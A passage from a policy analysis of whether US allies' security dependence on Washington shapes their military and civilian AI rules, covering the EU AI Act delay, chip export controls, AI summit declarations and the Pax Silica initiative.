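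The European Union's €150 billion loan scheme for joint arms purchases, adopted in May 2025, is better evidence because its rules directly concern dependence. Small drones and military AI are eligible. No more than 35 per cent of the value of a product's components can come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries. For the more complex systems, including AI, European companies must also be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. These rules would make it harder for Washington to ground a drone by withholding a software update.

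Such purchases could make it easier for European governments to sign a treaty that Washington rejects, because their armies would rely less on American software. But by then, European drone manufacturers would have factories and export orders to protect, and might lobby against the treaty.

### Evidence that would separate the two effects

A text can show whether doubt makes states hold on to weapons only if it restricts a weapon. It can show whether doubt weakens deference only if Washington objects to it. The A Coruña principles met the second condition but hardly the first. The landmine treaty restricted a weapon, but Washington had never joined it and did not punish allies for belonging. Neither case can show which effect is larger, and several future observations would be more useful:

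- **Changes in one country's position after American troops leave it.** Romania lost part of an American brigade after October 2025, but it endorsed the A Coruña text and stayed in the landmine treaty. Poland kept its American forces and did neither. That is the reverse of what one would expect if troop cuts made states cling to weapons, although Romania has no land border with Russia.
- **The exceptions that allies request.** A government that wants to exempt drones defending its own territory is probably worried about fighting alone. One that wants permission to use American systems in joint operations is more worried about its relationship with Washington.
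- **What happens if Washington changes its mind.** If a later administration endorsed the A Coruña text without sending more troops to Europe, and the Baltic states then joined, deference would be the likelier reason for their absence.

The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons may provide the first case that meets both conditions, since the experts could draft a real restriction by 2028 and the United States opposes a binding one. If Hegseth's review of American forces in Europe leads to cuts in some countries but not in their neighbours, the positions those governments take in Geneva before and after the cuts would be much better evidence than the signatures from one summit.

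## Whether dependence on the United States shapes allies' rules for civilian AI

The presence of American troops in Germany could affect whether a German employer may use AI to sort job applications only if someone linked the two issues. JD Vance made a similar link in September 2024, two months before he was elected vice-president. He argued that if NATO wanted continued American support, Europeans should respect American ideas of free speech, and he complained about the EU's treatment of Elon Musk's platform X.

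### How an American objection could change an ally's law

Pressure of this kind would work in four steps:

1. An ally relies on the United States for defence, and also for chips, cloud services and AI models.
2. It plans a rule that would cost American companies money or restrict what they sell.
3. Washington objects, or the ally expects it to.
4. The ally compares the value of the rule with the harm a quarrel could do, and weakens or delays the rule if the harm looks greater.

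An ally may weaken a rule because it gave in to an explicit threat, wanted to avoid a dispute it saw coming, or agreed with Washington. A weaker rule alone therefore does not prove that dependence on the United States shaped it. Threats are the easiest to document. For example, Canada was due to start collecting a tax on large technology companies on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later. Avoiding a dispute in advance leaves few traces, because officials rarely record proposals they never made. If an ally agreed with Washington, there should be signs that it wanted the change before Washington asked.

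Trump threatened Canada with tariffs but did not bring its defence into the dispute. A president can raise or lower a tariff within days, whereas a threat to withdraw troops over a digital tax would be hard to believe and would please Russia.

### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Its bans on a few uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models that August. The requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026. American officials objected to EU digital rules throughout this period:

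| Date | American step | European step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry | The European Commission announced that week that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI |
| April–July 2025 | The US mission in Brussels objected to a code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission published the code anyway |
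| August–September 2025 | Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory | The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion less than two weeks later |
| November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules | Five days earlier, the Commission had proposed to delay the high-risk requirements |
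| December 2025 | The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from the United States | The Commission had fined X €120 million earlier that month |

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the delay on 7 May 2026 (Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). The governments gave final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The requirements will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) also cites an estimate that compliance will cost €29,300 a year for each system.

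European governments and companies had their own reasons to want more time. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, blamed complex regulation for part of Europe's weak growth. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November, Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported a delay.

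Security dependence does not easily explain Macron's support, because France relies on American protection less than most EU countries do. The contents of the law also point to domestic causes. The delay helps European makers of machinery and medical devices but leaves in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. A government trying to satisfy Washington would probably have started with the rules American companies disliked most. The new law also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexualised fake images of real people. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes keep the main provisions of the original.

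The delay did not satisfy European industry either. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) found that companies considered the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real.

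American pressure may still have contributed slightly to the delay. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports, and the two sides later promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable, but governments that wanted to keep the trade deal had another reason to support a delay they already favoured.

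Security dependence had more influence on the trade deal than on the AI Act. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the deal by saying it was also about security and Ukraine. Europe might have retaliated against American tariffs if it had not needed American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. Fear of losing that help may therefore have made the EU accept worse trade terms, while its AI rules may have depended mostly on domestic politics.

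### Two AI laws under the same umbrella

Japan and South Korea have the same kind of American protection, and both negotiated over tariffs with Trump in 2025, but their AI laws are quite different. Japan's law, which parliament passed in May 2025, promotes research, relies on guidance and imposes no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems and label AI-generated content. It also requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. Its fines are low, and the government has promised not to impose them for at least a year.

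The United States directly pressured South Korea over its other digital laws. South Korea's ruling party held back a bill on online platforms during the tariff talks. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, Seoul promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. In the same document, the United States supported South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and renewed its promise of extended deterrence.

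The US–South Korean deal is the clearest case of a protector and an ally settling defence and digital rules together. But most of the deal concerned tariffs and $350 billion of South Korean investment, so it is hard to tell what Seoul received in return for its digital promise. South Korea's AI law still took effect two months later. Japan has similar US protection but a different AI law, and it had preferred voluntary guidance since well before Trump's return, so domestic politics better explains both countries' choices.

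### Chip controls against China

Washington has had more success getting allies to restrict exports to China. Three months after the American chip controls of October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington on chipmaking equipment. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's machines followed in September. Both governments cited their own security and avoided naming China.

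The Netherlands and Japan had a further reason to agree, because the United States claims authority over some foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. ASML, for example, makes its light sources in San Diego. In 2023 the United States used this authority to restrict some older ASML machines that Dutch rules still allowed. When it extended its authority over foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own controls.

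South Korea cooperated mostly by obeying American rules. It did not adopt comparable controls of its own and received no such exemption. Its two large memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have major factories in China, and for several years the South Korean government's main concern was getting American permission to keep supplying those factories. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw the companies' open-ended permission, which it then replaced with annual licences.

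The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all depend on American protection, so that dependence alone cannot explain why South Korea did less. American authority over the technology and a shared suspicion of China explain more. Dutch intelligence agencies have warned for years about Chinese theft of technology, and Japan would be close to any war over Taiwan.

Dutch cooperation also had limits. The Netherlands took part in the December 2025 meeting that launched Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, but did not sign the declaration at first, as Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports. That week, Washington announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* describes as inconsistent with the initiative's aims. An ally that gives up sales to China at Washington's request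 has reason to resent Washington letting an American company sell there.

### Who signed at the civilian summits

The declarations from the civilian AI summits give a less technical test, because each government decides whether to sign.

| Summit | Main statement | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
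| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations supported inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 governments and organisations endorsed voluntary principles on access, growth and trusted AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

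Washington signed the Delhi Declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. *75 Nations Sign the Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), a blog post by Intelligibberish, attributes the signature to the declaration being a statement of principles that did not threaten American companies. Russia and Iran also signed, according to MeriTalk, which suggests that the text demanded little.

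#### Why Britain refused in Paris

The British government said the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Keir Starmer's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons for refusing. Britain did support separate summit initiatives on cybersecurity and sustainable AI. Its objection fit the approach of the Bletchley summit, which Britain had organised around severe risks.

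Britain's actions before and after the summit make its official explanation less convincing. Two weeks after the summit, Starmer was due in Washington to ask for American support for a European force in Ukraine and to try to avoid new tariffs. A Labour MP told *The Guardian* that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States, and feared that American companies might stop working with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government also postponed a planned AI bill. A year later, Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi text, which was hardly more specific about security than the one Britain had refused in Paris.

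Britain therefore probably declined to sign in Paris partly because it anticipated what Washington wanted. Security is hard to separate from trade here, because Starmer needed American help with both. But Japan, South Korea, Poland and Estonia all signed, and each has at least as much to fear from losing American protection. If dependence were enough to make an ally follow Washington, they should have refused too. Britain's hopes for a special relationship with American AI companies seem to have set it apart.

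The United States still put pressure on Britain after the refusal. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement between the two countries, partly over Britain's digital services tax.

#### The Council of Europe convention

The United States influenced the Council of Europe's AI convention without making any public threat. The Biden administration wanted the treaty to cover public authorities but not private companies, while the EU wanted it to cover both. The compromise lets each party either apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or deal with the risks in some other way. European negotiators accepted a weaker text partly to get the United States to sign.

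The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the opening day, 5 September 2024, along with Britain, the EU and several others. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025. The US signature does not oblige the Trump administration to ratify, so Europe could lose the American support it gained by making a lasting concession.

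### What Washington offers its partners

The Trump administration also tries to shape allies' choices by selling them American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an AI export programme. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries, and the government can help with loans and diplomatic support. The buyer gets a working system faster than it could build one, but it may have to keep its own rules compatible with that system because replacing it would be expensive.

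Pax Silica covers everything that AI needs, from minerals to electricity, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as the front end of the effort to promote American technology. The main agreements and programmes are:

| Agreement or programme | Who takes part | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI export programme, July 2025 | Groups of companies, with foreign buyers | Packages of American AI, with government help on financing |
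| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 22 to 24 countries by mid-2026, depending on the count, and the EU | Cooperation on supply chains; not legally binding |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 governments | Support for "pro-innovation regulation" and investment |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners at first | Protection of sensitive AI technology; working groups |

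By January 2026, Pax Silica's members included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. India joined in February. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined at a Washington summit in June, with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama due to sign that week. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Finland, Norway, Sweden and the Philippines were also members by then.

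US protection is a poor predictor of membership in Pax Silica. India, Qatar and Kazakhstan are members without an American defence treaty, while Canada, a NATO member, is not included. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the initiative. A country's minerals, money or factories seem to matter more than its place in an alliance. But in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, the two governments called economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation".

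The June statement comes closest to an American request about domestic rules. Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is milder. Signatories "aim to champion" a regulatory environment that fosters innovation, but do not promise to repeal or avoid any particular law.

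Members' next steps suggest that they still felt free to regulate. In September the leaders of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Australia and Singapore, all Pax Silica members, backed the appeal for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Britain, France and Japan did not sign it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France is among the least dependent of America's allies and Japan among the most, so dependence does not explain that division either.

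European governments were more wary in November, when Washington proposed to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. They objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten governments signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to follow a week later (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

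The offer has also met public opposition, and a government that wants American protection can still lose an election over a data centre. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a US treaty ally, protested against a planned AI hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*).

### Europe's own computing

The EU joined Pax Silica while trying to become less dependent on the United States. On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, with measures to raise demand for European chips and keep the most sensitive public-sector cloud services in Europe. EU ambassadors were due to approve Pax Silica membership the same day, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly favoured joining. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted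 a Euronews report in which French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe" (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

Nine days later, the United States issued an order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The EU still signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, before Washington had lifted the order. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says membership contributes to Europe's own technological sovereignty. Membership can support that aim because Europe cannot build its own data centres without foreign chips.

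The largest part of the European plan is a group of up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. The Commission expects to choose their builders in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica as It Plans Up to Seven* (2026). In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the cost at about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. On 2 December the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI, and published a *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

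Späth (2026), of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues in *The Great AI Game* that only the United States and China can realistically control every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and that other countries can only choose and diversify their dependencies. He expects most countries to manage without a leading model of their own, because freely downloadable models have tended to catch up with the leading ones within months. This would make it less damaging if the United States cut off access, but many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

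European computing centres would give governments more control over their data and guarantee researchers some capacity, but they would do less to protect the EU's rules from American pressure. In the 2025 trade deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for them. Until Europe had another supplier, the centres would therefore make Trump's threat to limit chip exports over digital rules more serious.
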